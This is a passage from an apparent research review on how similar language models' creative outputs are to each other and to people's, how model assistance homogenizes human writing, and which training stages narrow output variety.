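In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave three standard creativity tests to 22 models and 102 people recruited online. The final version was published in March 2026 as *Large language models are homogeneously creative*. In the first test, participants list unusual uses of an object, and in the second, they list ten unrelated words. In the third, they start from a given word and write a chain of up to 20 words, each suggested by the one before. Duke University's *LLMs Are Different. LLMs Are the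 Same* gives an example that runs from fire through candle, wax, hair, comb, honey, bee and stripes to zebra.

The main comparison used seven models, each from a different company, so that similarities between related models wouldn't inflate the result. The researchers embedded each participant's full answer to a prompt as one text and compared it with every other participant's. The similarities in the table are 1 minus the distances they reported.

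| Test | Similarity between models | Similarity between people | Gap, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses for an object | 0.541 | 0.262 | 2.2 |
| Chain of words | 0.466 | 0.165 | 2.0 |
| Ten unrelated words | 0.335 | 0.181 | 1.4 |

These gaps are very large, even though the models were about as original as people when scored one at a time. They did slightly better on the uses and unrelated-words tasks and slightly worse on the chains task. As with the product ideas, answers that scored well individually had little variety as a set.

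Wenger and Kenett's first prompt for the uses test produced wordier answers from the models than people gave, so they reworded it until the uses were roughly the same length. They also ran a stricter check that kept only one-word uses. Similarity was then 0.292 between models and 0.150 between people. The gap had halved in absolute terms but was still more than one standard deviation. They conclude that the substance of the answers explains the difference. A more cautious reading is that substance explains much of it, but some of the original gap may have come from phrasing or the number of uses in each list. The test with ten unrelated words avoids most of these problems because people and models give the same number of single words, and it has the smallest gap of the three tests.

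The seven models make only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so the study's very small p-values overstate the evidence. The human data are more reliable, because any chatbot answers among them would probably have narrowed the gap between people and models. The researchers also checked older human answers, mostly collected in person before chatbots were common, and found roughly the same amount of variety.

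Asking the models to be creative made their answers somewhat less alike. Instructions to be bold, with a promise of $200 for the top score, reduced similarity on the uses test from 0.541 to 0.424, which closed about 40% of the gap with people. Even instructions to be "unoriginal, bland, and soulless" reduced it slightly, to 0.508. Perhaps almost any unusual instruction moves models away from a shared default.

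In the 2025 version, five Llama models, all from the same company, were only slightly more similar to each other on the uses test than unrelated models were (an average of 0.559 against 0.555). PsyPost's *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models* reports a larger difference between same-company and unrelated models in the final study.

The pattern also holds outside English. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* finds that models' answers were more alike than people's in every language tested. Averaged across languages, similarity was 0.857 for repeated answers from one model and 0.750 for answers from different models, so switching models adds more variety than asking the same one again. Most pairs of models were also more alike than the human baseline of 0.657. The largest gap between a model and people was 0.33, for Gemma 3 27B in Japanese. The human sample was small, at about three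 people per question, but a chance result is unlikely because the difference had the same direction in every language.

### One word at a time

Asking for one-word answers avoids the arguments about embeddings. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) gave 105 models 96 prompts, such as to name a tree, a tool or a cheese, with eight attempts at each. Oak made up 95% of the trees and hammer 95% of the tools. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of the responses, and in the median category the most common answer made up 58%. When models were asked simply to pick a word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity".

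The one-word limit doesn't seem to explain the agreement. When Parikh removed it and took the first tree each model named, 95% were still oaks. Weak models don't explain it either, because the answers of the 87 models from major labs and business suppliers were slightly more concentrated than those of the full set.

Parikh compared the models' answers with published surveys, conducted around 2004, in which American students listed as many members of a category as they could. The comparison uses only each student's first answer in each category. On average, the most common answer made up 36% of the students' answers and 69% of the models', and the models were more concentrated in 18 of 20 categories. One exception was countries, where 66% of the students named the United States first, while the models named it in 2 of 820 answers.

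Pooling eight answers from each model differs slightly from taking one from each person, so Parikh also counted only each model's most frequent answer. On the 14 categories with full human data, the effective number of answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people. The human baseline isn't matched, because the people were students from one narrow group two decades ago and were making lists. But a broader group would probably have given more varied answers.

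Of the models' votes, 92% went to answers that at least one person had also given. But the models' most common answer matched the people's in only 5 of the 14 categories. Raising a model's temperature would not correct this mismatch, because it leaves the ranking of answers unchanged. Some of the disagreement may be due to the students' age and nationality.

Answers that are common among people can also be very rare among models. Orange was the first fruit named by 14% of the students but accounted for only 3 of the models' 828 answers. At those rates, ten people would fail to mention an orange about 22% of the time, while a hundred answers drawn from the pooled models would fail to mention one about 70% of the time. All of these models can describe an orange. A plan with the same frequencies would likewise be rarely suggested to the agent meant to consider it, even though every model in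 the pool could describe it.

Models tend to agree on second choices too, so excluding the favourite adds only limited variety. Mustard made up 91% of the answers for condiments other than ketchup, and Tesla made up 95% for inventors other than Edison. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, the number of different fruits rose from 4 to 12, but durian and rambutan made up 78% of the answers.

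*Reach Into The CHOIR* (2026) describes a method in which models repeatedly write ranked lists under varied prompt wording and temperature. Narrow questions kept producing the same few concepts, but broad ones could produce a familiar first answer followed by alternatives that were stable and distinctive to a particular model. Studies that collect one answer at a time may therefore understate how much models differ, although a distinctive alternative isn't necessarily one that people would think of.

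Models also vary widely in how conventional their first answers are. Parikh scores an answer by how rare it is among all the other models. If they give answer a with probability p(a), the score is

surprisal = −log₂ p(a)

and a model's score is the average over its answers, with a small adjustment for answers that no other model gave. An answer that half the others give scores 1 bit, and each additional bit means that it is half as common. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest average, at 1.00, while Phi-4, a small open model from Microsoft, had the highest, at 5.30. No other model gave 32% of Phi-4's answers.

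Adding Phi-4 to a pool would make it more varied, but not always usefully. Parikh checked 22 of its unique answers and found that 15 were valid, such as pectolite for a mineral. Most of the rest were in the wrong category, such as "barometer" for a type of weather. A program can easily filter out wrong-category answers, but bad plans are harder to spot.

### Three years of releases

Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, examined whether the similarity between different models' answers changed over time. They tested 68 models from 12 companies, released between March 2023 and July 2026. Each model answered each of Jiang and colleagues' 100 requests once and listed unusual uses for ten objects. The researchers divided the releases into nine consecutive periods and, within each period, measured the embedding distance (1 minus the similarity) between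 answers from different companies' models.

On the uses test, the average distance fell from about 0.50 in the earliest period to below 0.40 in the latest. The fitted slope was −0.0139 per period, or about −0.11 over the whole range. For the open-ended requests, the distance fell from about 0.34 to just above 0.32, mostly from 2025 onwards, and the slope was only −0.0017 per period. To keep companies with many models from dominating, the researchers repeated the analysis 1,000 times with one randomly chosen model per company in each period. Every repetition gave a downward slope on both sets of prompts.

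That makes the direction convincing for these embeddings, but the cause is still unknown. The analysis doesn't control for length, the problem that Liu and Shu found to be worst in studies that follow texts over time. A model's whole list of uses also counts as one text, so newer models could look more alike because they write longer lists. This is a realistic concern because in Rudnicka and Juzek's *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026), the newer of two groups of models wrote much longer essays than the 2024 group in response to the same prompts. The decline was also much smaller on the open-ended requests, which is another reason not to read the uses result as a general collapse.

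The one-word census, where answer length can't affect the result, shows a weaker trend. Across six major companies, later releases gave more conventional answers on average, with a correlation of −0.27 between release order and surprisal. But companies release both large and small models, and when Parikh compared only models of the same tier, the correlation shrank to −0.12, which could easily be chance. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conventional over time, while several of Claude's fifth-generation models moved the other way. Some companies' models are probably converging, though probably not every new release is closer to the rest.

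The distance between companies could really fall without each model becoming more repetitive. If two models give idea i with probabilities pᵢ and rᵢ, two answers from the first model match with probability Σᵢ pᵢ², while one answer from each model match with probability Σᵢ pᵢrᵢ. For example, one older model might always compare time to a river and another always to a thief, while their successors both choose evenly among a river, a thief, a train and a candle. The chance that two answers from the same model match then falls from 1 to 1/4, while the chance that answers from different models match rises from 0 to 1/4.

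| | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that two answers from one model match | 100% | 25% |
| Chance that answers from different models match | 0% | 25% |
| Effective number of ideas, one model | 1 | 4 |
| Effective number of ideas, both models pooled | 2 | 4 |

The newer models are individually more varied, yet they agree with each other more often. Someone who asked each model once would see convergence, even though sampling both many times would produce twice as many ideas as before. Patel and colleagues took one answer per model and prompt, so their data can show agreement between models but not variety within each one. Their result is therefore compatible with Terwiesch and colleagues' finding that most of the later models they tried were more varied than GPT-4.

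DeepSeek's v3.2 gave more varied answers than its earlier v3-0324. The earlier model gave the same word all eight times in 35 of the census's 96 categories, while v3.2 did so in only 7. The newer model's answers also differed more from those of other models, with an average surprisal of 3.23 bits, compared with 1.61 for v3-0324. At a temperature of 0, this difference shrank to about half a bit, so v3.2's first choices weren't especially unusual, and it differed mainly because it chose other words more often.

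### Distinct styles, similar ideas

People who use several chatbots often say they can tell them apart, and the evidence supports them. Rudnicka and Juzek compared essays on climate change, maths anxiety and other social topics, collected from six models in 2024 and six in 2026. For the essays on health misinformation, they measured how often each model used 150 common words and plotted the results in two dimensions. Samples from the same model were close together. Two years after the first run of Mistral 7B, one of the older models, they ran it twice more, and the two new samples were almost at the same point, near the original.

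The differences between models can be large. In the 2026 collection, Claude Haiku 4.5 used about 30,600 contractions, such as "don't" and "it's", per million words, while GPT-5.4 Mini used about 1,200. Haiku also opened 46% of its essays with a safety disclaimer, compared with 0.2% for GPT-5.4 Mini. The 2026 models were further apart than the 2024 models on both the map's main axis and the frequency of contractions. Twelve models is a small sample, but these results don't support the idea that a shared style explains the falling distance between companies.

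Models with recognisably different styles can still have the same ideas. Two models could both compare time to a river, one in short sentences full of contractions and the other in formal prose. Such differences in style lower embedding similarity, so comparisons between models from different companies may understate how often their ideas coincide. Comparisons of repeated answers from one model may overstate it, because all the answers share a style.

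Models from the same family resemble each other in their answers as well as their style. In Parikh's census, the model with the most similar unusual answers came from the same family in 56 of 93 cases, compared with about 43 expected by chance. A pool of models from several companies should therefore produce a somewhat wider range of answers than an equally large pool from one company. The gain may be modest, since the seven models in Wenger and Kenett's main comparison all came from different companies and were still much more alike than people were.

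## People who write and brainstorm with a model

A model that gives everyone similar answers can also make its users' work more alike. Suppose several people are each writing a story about the sea. On their own, one might start with a grandfather's fishing boat and another with a seasick cook. If they all ask the same model for an idea and each keeps part of it, their stories will share something they otherwise wouldn't, even if nobody copies the model outright.

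The amount of convergence depends heavily on how many people take the suggestion. Let a be the share of people who use the model's idea. Let h be the chance that two people's own ideas match, m the chance that two of the model's ideas match, and c the chance that a person's idea matches one of the model's. The chance that two randomly chosen people end up with the same idea is then

P(match) = (1 − a)²h + 2a(1 − a)c + a²m

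Suppose two ideas match 2% of the time when at least one comes from a person, and 50% of the time when both come from the model. The chance that two people submit matching ideas then rises from 2% when nobody uses the model's idea to 2.5% when one person in ten does, 6.3% when three in ten do, and 14% when half do.

### Story ideas from GPT-4

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, ran the experiment that much of the later work builds on. They asked 293 people in the UK to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults about an adventure on the open seas, in the jungle or on another planet. One group wrote alone, a second could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Writers couldn't paste the ideas into their stories or change the request that went to GPT-4.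 Of the writers who could ask for ideas, 88% asked for at least one.

Another 600 people rated the stories on nine-point scales before learning which writers had used GPT-4. "Usefulness" means that a story suits its audience and could become a publishable book. The table's last two columns show changes from the first.

| | No model | One idea | Up to five ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | 95 | 100 | 98 |
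| Novelty | baseline | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness | baseline | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories, in points out of 100 | baseline | +0.87 | +0.72 |
| Similarity to a GPT-4 idea, in points out of 100 | 82.9 | +4.3 | +4.1 |

The gains went mostly to people who had done poorly on a word-association test of creativity. When these writers could get up to five ideas from GPT-4, raters found their stories up to 27% better written. The most creative writers' stories scored about equally well with or without GPT-4's ideas.

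To measure similarity, Doshi and Hauser compared the embedding of each story with the average embedding of the others in its group. The scores of the unaided stories spanned only 8.1 points. If those scores roughly followed a bell curve, an increase of 0.87 points is about half a standard deviation. The last row of the table supports the explanation that writers kept part of what GPT-4 offered. Letting writers choose from up to five ideas hardly reduced the convergence, presumably because GPT-4's answers to the same request resembled one another.

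The similarity result is less reliable than the ratings, because Liu and Shu found that a standard correction to the embeddings reversed it. The study's design could also make the effect look larger or smaller than it would be in ordinary use. Everyone with the same topic sent GPT-4 the same request, whereas ordinary users would describe their half-formed plots and get more varied replies. But ordinary users can also paste in whole paragraphs, which the writers in this study couldn't do.

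Doshi and Hauser compare writing with GPT-4 to a social dilemma, in which each person does what is best for themselves and the group ends up worse off. A writer whose stories get better ratings with GPT-4 has a reason to keep using it, and as more writers do the same, stories become more alike. The experiment supports both the benefit to individual writers and the increase in similarity, but it doesn't show that readers or writers end up worse off overall. Readers might prefer better stories even if they are slightly more alike. The benefit to each writer might also shrink as more people use the tool, because a plot that seems novel at first would seem stale to someone who had read it many times.

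### Suggestions while typing

In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) had 38 freelance writers produce 300 short argumentative essays on ten topics, such as what students should learn at school. In each session, a writer wrote one essay alone, one with the pretrained model GPT-3, and one with InstructGPT, a related model that OpenAI had post-trained on human feedback. Writers could press a key to see five possible continuations of their text. They accepted about 70% of the suggestions they requested, and the models contributed about a third of the text.

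The essays written with InstructGPT were more alike than those written alone or with GPT-3. After a model reduced each essay to its key points, the average overlap in wording between essays on the same topic was 0.154 for people working alone, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT. Only the InstructGPT figure clearly differed from the others, but the GPT-3 figure was about a third of the way from the figure for people working alone to the InstructGPT figure, so GPT-3 may have had a small effect.

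The convergence came mainly from the passages InstructGPT supplied. The text that writers typed themselves was no less varied with InstructGPT than without it.

Anderson, Shah and Kreminski found a similar pattern in an early brainstorming study in 2024. People using ChatGPT each produced more ideas, but the group's ideas were more alike because ChatGPT proposed similar ones to different users, according to *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (Inoshita, Omura and colleagues, 2026).

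### Pooling the experiments

The largest review so far, *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026), combines 61 results from 19 studies that compared people using generative AI with people working without it. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), gives the pooled effect as 0.334 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen piece of assisted work would be more typical of its group than a randomly chosen unassisted piece about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The effect persisted in sensitivity checks, and publication bias didn't explain it.

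An earlier review, *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), estimated a much larger effect, with AI reducing the variety of people's ideas by 0.86 standard deviations, or 73% on the same scale. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.40 to 1.33, so its lower end is close to de Rooij and Biskjaer's estimate. The review covers 28 studies, but the 0.86 figure comes from only six comparisons in four of them, and the six results differ far more than chance would explain. Without one outlier, the estimate falls to 0.66.

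The choice of studies probably explains some of the remaining gap. Holzner and colleagues searched for titles containing words such as "creative" or "idea", and the 28 studies they included don't include Padmakumar and He's. A large experiment by Ashkinaze and colleagues, which found that seeing AI ideas increased variety, is included but doesn't contribute to the variety estimate. One of the four studies that do contribute seems to compare people's stories with stories that models wrote alone, which would probably show a larger difference in variety than a comparison with assisted writing.

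Comparing each story with the average of all the others, as Doshi and Hauser did, also inflates effects expressed in standard deviations. It did so for GPT-4's product ideas. The smaller estimate is the better guide because it draws on many more results, but neither estimate measures how many distinct ideas a group loses.

De Rooij and Biskjaer found the strongest convergence when people had to solve a defined problem. Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, gives the example of improving public transport. Convergence was weaker in more open-ended exercises, such as listing creative uses for a paperclip. People may rely more on the model's most predictable suggestions when the problem is defined.

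However, *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) reports almost the opposite. An assistant that made suggestions narrowed people's ideas for unusual uses of objects but left their product ideas varied, perhaps because inventing a product made people think about real needs. One that asked questions left people with more varied ideas than they started with. Differences between tasks in a review can also come from the models, instructions and measures each study used, so the evidence that the task affects convergence is weaker than the evidence that some convergence occurs.

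### Similar style, different ideas

People often use a model to polish something they have already written. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) studied how this affects style, using more than 880,000 texts across seven data sets. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the final version in 2026.

In the controlled part of the study, three models rewrote 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 computer science abstracts from before ChatGPT's release. Rewriting generally reduced the variance of a writing-complexity score, and the significant reductions ranged from 21% to 50% across the study's data sets and models. In one exception, the variance rose by about 23% when the researchers asked Llama 3 to correct the syntax and grammar of the abstracts.

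The content changed much less. In 87% of cases, the embeddings of the original and the rewrite had a cosine similarity above 0.95. In one example, the narrator struggles against straps that hold them to a wooden chair, and all twelve rewrites keep this, whether the instruction was to make the passage plainer, shorter or more academic. These embeddings rate many texts as similar, so a score of 0.95 is weaker evidence than it sounds. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, which also used embeddings from OpenAI, unaided stories scored 0.83 on average against a GPT-4 idea that their writers had never seen. The scores are still good evidence that the main content survived, but they may not reflect a changed detail or a weakened argument.

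The two experiments therefore examine different kinds of similarity, one in ideas and the other mostly in wording. Doshi and Hauser's writers took ideas from GPT-4 but wrote their own sentences, whereas the rewriting models received finished texts and mostly changed the sentences. Someone who plans a project alone and has a model edit the proposal may sound like everyone else while proposing something different. If they ask a model for the plan and write it up themselves, the plan may resemble other people's even though the wording is distinct.

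Essays can also converge in structure. Inoshita and colleagues had a model revise 1,375 student essays about car-free cities and the US Electoral College. Variance in how the essays connected their points fell by 70% to 78%, but the range of perspectives became more varied. Specific instructions, such as to add counterarguments, also made the depth of argument more varied. The students took no part in the revision, and in practice they might accept only some of the changes.

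Evidence from published writing is harder to interpret. Sourati and colleagues also followed Reddit stories, local news and computer science abstracts from 2018 into the ChatGPT era. In all three, the trend in the variance of writing complexity became more negative after ChatGPT's release. But the abstracts were already becoming more uniform, and only the news articles showed a clear immediate drop. Monthly changes in the share of AI-written text helped predict later changes in variance for the abstracts and the Reddit stories, but not for the news. These results are consistent with AI causing part of the trend, but changes in who was writing, or in what they wrote about, could produce a similar pattern.

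*What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) adds evidence that AI has influenced scientific style. It compares more than 37,000 papers on language processing from the two years before and after ChatGPT's release. The changes in wording and style broadly match those that models made when improving 3,000 human-written passages. In a small pilot, readers found the improved passages more understandable and exciting, so a more uniform style can still be better for readers.

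Rewriting text with a model also makes writers harder to tell apart. Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers on original texts to predict traits such as age group, gender and political affiliation. The classifiers were about six percentage points less accurate on rewritten versions. Some of the drop may reflect unfamiliar wording rather than lost information. But the errors were skewed toward classifying writers as older, male or Democratic. That would be a problem when imitating a particular person, even if the person's ideas were preserved.

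### When AI ideas add variety

*How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence against a general narrowing effect. Its 844 volunteers each ranked example ideas, then suggested creative uses for objects such as a tire or a shoe. In the control condition, all six examples came from the most recent participants in the same chain of 20 people. In the other conditions, a few or many came from ChatGPT, with or without a label identifying them as such.

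People who saw many AI ideas produced a more varied pool of ideas than the control group, whether or not the AI ideas were labeled. The difference was moderate, at 0.31 with labels and 0.26 without, on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means complete separation. Seeing only a few AI ideas had little or no effect. The ideas did not differ in average creativity, as scored by a program that rates originality.

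In the control chains, ideas became more alike as people built on what others had just suggested. The average distance between ideas fell by about 0.4 points out of 100 with each person, but in the chains with many AI ideas it held steady or rose slightly. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that the AI ideas partly undid this convergence.

The AI examples also differed from the human ones in that they came from outside the chain. Ideas from people in a different chain might have countered the convergence just as well, or better, but the experiment didn't test this. It shows that an AI can help a group that is recycling its own ideas. It doesn't contradict the finding that people who would have worked separately produce more similar results when they consult the same model.

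The timing of a person's contribution may also matter. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) passed stories through six stages: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. The finished stories had an average embedding distance of 0.53 when a different person handled each stage and 0.19 when GPT-4 Turbo handled them all, though raters found the GPT-4 Turbo stories more creative (5.10 against 4.35 out of 7). In two of the GPT-4 Turbo stories, a researcher treats a conscious AI as compensation for the loss of his daughter.

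Li and colleagues then gave a person one role in an otherwise automated story-writing process. Having a person write the plan made the stories more varied without lowering their creativity ratings, and the added variety remained after AI drafted and revised them. Having a person do the revising also added variety but lowered the ratings. Having a person write or review the draft added much less variety than having one plan or revise.

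The advantage of human planning makes sense because GPT-4 Turbo mostly paraphrased and elaborated on what it received, while people more often dropped or transformed parts of the story. A model that elaborates on 24 different plans will produce 24 fairly different stories. Some of the human variety was less useful. One person's draft ignored the prompt about an AI becoming conscious and described a young man sleeping on a bench, before the next person reworked it to fit. The results come from an older model at a temperature of 0.5, so newer models might start from a wider range of plans.

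Using two assistants might also reduce homogenization. In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026) had people write essays alone, with feedback from one assistant (GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6), or with feedback from both in different roles. For a creative essay, one assistant concentrated on imagination and the other on structure. The average similarity between the essays' key points was 0.735 for people working alone, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with two.

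One assistant therefore produced a small convergence even though it gave only short comments. The direct comparison between one assistant and two was inconclusive (p = 0.065), so the benefit of the second could be chance. It is also unclear whether any benefit came from the second model or from the division of roles. If it came from the roles, one model playing both might work equally well. This is plausible because different models often give similar answers. People with two assistants were the most likely to feel overwhelmed or confused.

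### After people stop using the model

Homogenization may last longer than the improvement in performance that a model gives. *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024) followed 61 college students through a week of creative tasks and tested them again 30 days later. Students who used ChatGPT did better while they had it, but returned to their starting level when they worked without it on the seventh day and at the 30-day test. Their ideas still remained more alike than those of students who had never used it.

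*Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024) reports a similar effect from a model that suggested strategies for generating ideas. People who received the strategies produced less varied sets of ideas, both while using the model and afterwards. The effect may have lasted because a strategy is easier to apply to a new task than a particular idea is. A class that learned one brainstorming method from a human teacher might produce similar ideas for the same reason.

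De Rooij and Biskjaer also found signs of a lasting effect when they pooled studies that gave people new tasks after they had used AI, but they call the evidence preliminary because there were few such studies. Padmakumar and He found that the sentences people wrote themselves stayed as varied as before, but the essays took about 15 minutes, so the study leaves open what happens after months of regular use.

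Language models may influence how people speak even when they aren't using a writing tool. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) finds that some words overused by models have become more common in unscripted spoken English. The change is moderate and limited to certain words. There is no comparison population that never encountered AI text, so the models may have caused the change or amplified a trend that was already under way. Speakers who pick up a model's vocabulary also don't necessarily pick up its ideas.

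### Imitators trained on newer text

Language models learn by imitating what people write, and models now contribute to much of that writing. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable web pages in August 2026 contained text written or edited by AI. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

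For a system that imitates plans, how people used the model matters more than how much they used it. If a person devised a plan and a model only polished the wording, the system can still learn that plan. It loses the plans that people would have devised if a model hadn't supplied others.

Suppose one unaided person in a hundred would propose a particular plan, and models never suggest it. If a quarter of the plans in the training data came from models, a perfect imitator of that data would propose it 0.75% of the time instead of 1%. The plan would be missing from 47% of batches of a hundred proposals, compared with 37% for an imitator of unaided people. If models supplied three-quarters of the plans, it would be missing from 78% of batches. The damage from this dilution is probably modest at today's levels, since a quarter of web pages contain AI text but that doesn't mean models supplied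 a quarter of the plans. It could accumulate, though. Padmakumar and He warn of a feedback loop in which new models learn from homogenized text and then help people write more of it.

Whether this narrowness is a fault depends on whom the system is meant to imitate. If people in 2026 plan with a model's help, a faithful imitation of them should reproduce it. A developer who wants the plans people would reach on their own could train the system only on text from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but that text would not cover later tools and events.

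Filtering newer text would be difficult. Sourati and colleagues note that their detector recognises text written mostly by a model better than text that a person and a model wrote together. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, people typed every sentence of the stories, including those with plots from GPT-4, so even a perfect detector of machine-written sentences would not have flagged any of them.

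## Where the narrowing arises in training

A developer building an imitator can often choose between the pretrained version of a model and several post-trained ones. If learning to predict human text is enough to make a model narrow, none of these versions will cover the full range of human plans. If the narrowing comes from post-training, the pretrained version should be a much better imitator.

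The usual stages of post-training are supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference training on ranked answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass a check.

### Less predictable before post-training

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared the pretrained Llama 3.1 with four post-trained versions, at two model sizes. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the post-trained versions strongly favoured 7. The pretrained model's answers were spread much more evenly, though 7 was also its most common answer.

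In rock paper scissors, each model played an opponent that could see the model's probabilities for its next move and so could exploit any habit. The larger pretrained model lost 49% of its rounds, while the version post-trained by Meta lost 67%. In a hiding game, where a perfectly random player would escape about 86% of the time, the larger pretrained model escaped 76% of the time and its post-trained versions 31% to 53%.

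West and Potts also held four contests between short poems by the larger pretrained model and two post-trained versions. A pretrained poem won every contest for originality, which would happen by chance about one time in 81. No pretrained poem won for pleasantness, and raters' overall preferences matched pleasantness more closely than originality.

These results are good evidence that post-training removes variety, but they don't show that the pretrained model imitates people better. People also favour 7 when asked for a random number, and they avoid repeating numbers in a supposedly random list, as the post-trained versions did. A model that imitated people accurately would do the same.

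### Losses at each stage

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied OLMo 3 7B, whose developer releases the model after each training stage. They drew 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, from summarising news to writing stories. One version of the model learned to reason step by step from examples written by two other models. A second version started from the first, after its fine-tuning, and learned to answer directly, using examples from a broader set of sources. Six other versions went straight to reinforcement learning.

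The table shows the change in variety at each stage, as a percentage of the pretrained model's average embedding distance between answers.

| | Reasoning version | Direct-answer version | Reinforcement learning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62% | −38% | not used |
| Preference training | −4% | −23% | not used |
| Reinforcement learning | +4% | −5% | −7% |
| Variety remaining | 38% | 34% | 93% |

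The stage that reduces diversity most therefore depends on the training data as well as the method. In two older OLMo models, *Mind the Gap* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2025) found the largest loss at preference training instead.

Other models wrote many of the examples used for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is a form of imitation, but a model that imitates two other models will probably have narrower output than one that imitates millions of people. The loss of variety during fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that imitating human text produces narrow output. Training on the broader examples restored a median of 40% of the variety lost in the direct-answer version, though later stages removed the gain.

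Some of the lost variety may have been worthless. On story prompts, the pretrained model's 16 answers had a Vendi Score (a measure of variety) of about 6.9, compared with 2.6 for both finished versions. But an automated judge preferred the finished versions' stories more than 97% of the time. The versions trained only with reinforcement learning kept almost all the variety, but their stories were no better than the pretrained model's.

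For tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues separated useful variety from mistakes by looking only at correct answers. On one programming test, less than 10% of the fall in variety remained among correct answers, so nearly all of it came from removing errors. In maths, 57% to 64% remained. Stories and plans have no answer key, so it's much harder to tell how much of their lost variety was worth keeping.

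### Elias in the lighthouse

Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, tried to trace one case of repetition to the training data. They gave four small models five versions of the request "Write a story", 1,000 times each. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7B reasoning version of OLMo.

Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words: the names Elias, Mara and Elara, the word "lighthouse", and seven occupations (keeper, clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor). A lighthouse appeared in 51% of the stories and a keeper in 48%. Claude gave 56% of its stories the title "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

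Hamilton and Mimno then looked for the words in 2,700 contemporary novels and in OLMo's training data, which is public. The table gives occurrences per million words.

| Word | Models' stories | Published novels | Fiction in pretraining data | Stories in post-training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Mara | 5,200 | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
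| keeper | 1,495 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

The three names are much more common in the post-training stories than in the pretraining fiction, but far less common than in the models' own stories. Even compared with just the stories in its own post-training data, OLMo used "lighthouse" about 190 times as often and "Elara" about 60 times as often.

Only 3,053 of the 78,958 post-training stories contained any of the 11 words. The share was 3.0% in the fine-tuning data, 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. This makes the later stages a plausible source, but it is far from showing that the habit came from preference data. For each pair of answers, Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred one. If lighthouses were just as common in the rejected answers, those pairs would do little to train the model to favour lighthouses.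 Hamilton and Mimno also didn't sample the pretrained model, which might already write about lighthouses, or retrain a model without the suspect stories.

Overall word counts may also be the wrong comparison. Much of the post-training fiction is fan fiction about games, cartoons and Japanese media, and people who want that usually ask for it. A model could learn to write it on request and still write about a lighthouse keeper when the request gives no details. To test this, researchers would need to know how common lighthouses are in training answers to equally bare requests. Hamilton and Mimno report similar behaviour with more complex prompts, but they give no figures. They suggest that post-training may steer models away from copyrighted characters and adult content and towards tame stories like the lighthouse ones, but they haven't tested this.

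The human comparison is rough too. The word "lighthouse" appears in 0.09% of 272,600 stories from Reddit, but the writers were responding to specific prompts. The 11 words were also chosen because models use them so often. A fairer test would be to ask people simply to write a story, then find the 11 names, jobs and places they use most. Still, the gap between 51% and 0.09% is so large that these problems probably don't explain all of it.

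### Preferences that come from pretraining

Fortier and colleagues argue that models learn their most common answers in pretraining and that post-training mostly brings them out. They sampled four models after each stage of post-training, using the 100 requests from *Artificial Hivemind*. Average similarity was already 0.71 to 0.81 after supervised fine-tuning and rose to between 0.81 and 0.84 by the end of post-training. The set of requests that produced the most uniform answers was nearly the same after fine-tuning as it was later.

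The comparison shows that much of the convergence arises before preference training. It doesn't show whether that convergence arises before fine-tuning, because it leaves out the pretrained models, which don't reliably answer requests. Karouzos and colleagues included a pretrained model and found a large loss of variety during fine-tuning.

Fortier and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors of the form "X is a Y". None of the metaphors was about the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or used the images that the model later produced most often. The examples taught the model a format, but it still compared time to a river in 57% of its answers and nostalgia to a photograph in 79%. The most common images for language and doubt were less frequent, with a map at 31% and a shadow at 20%.

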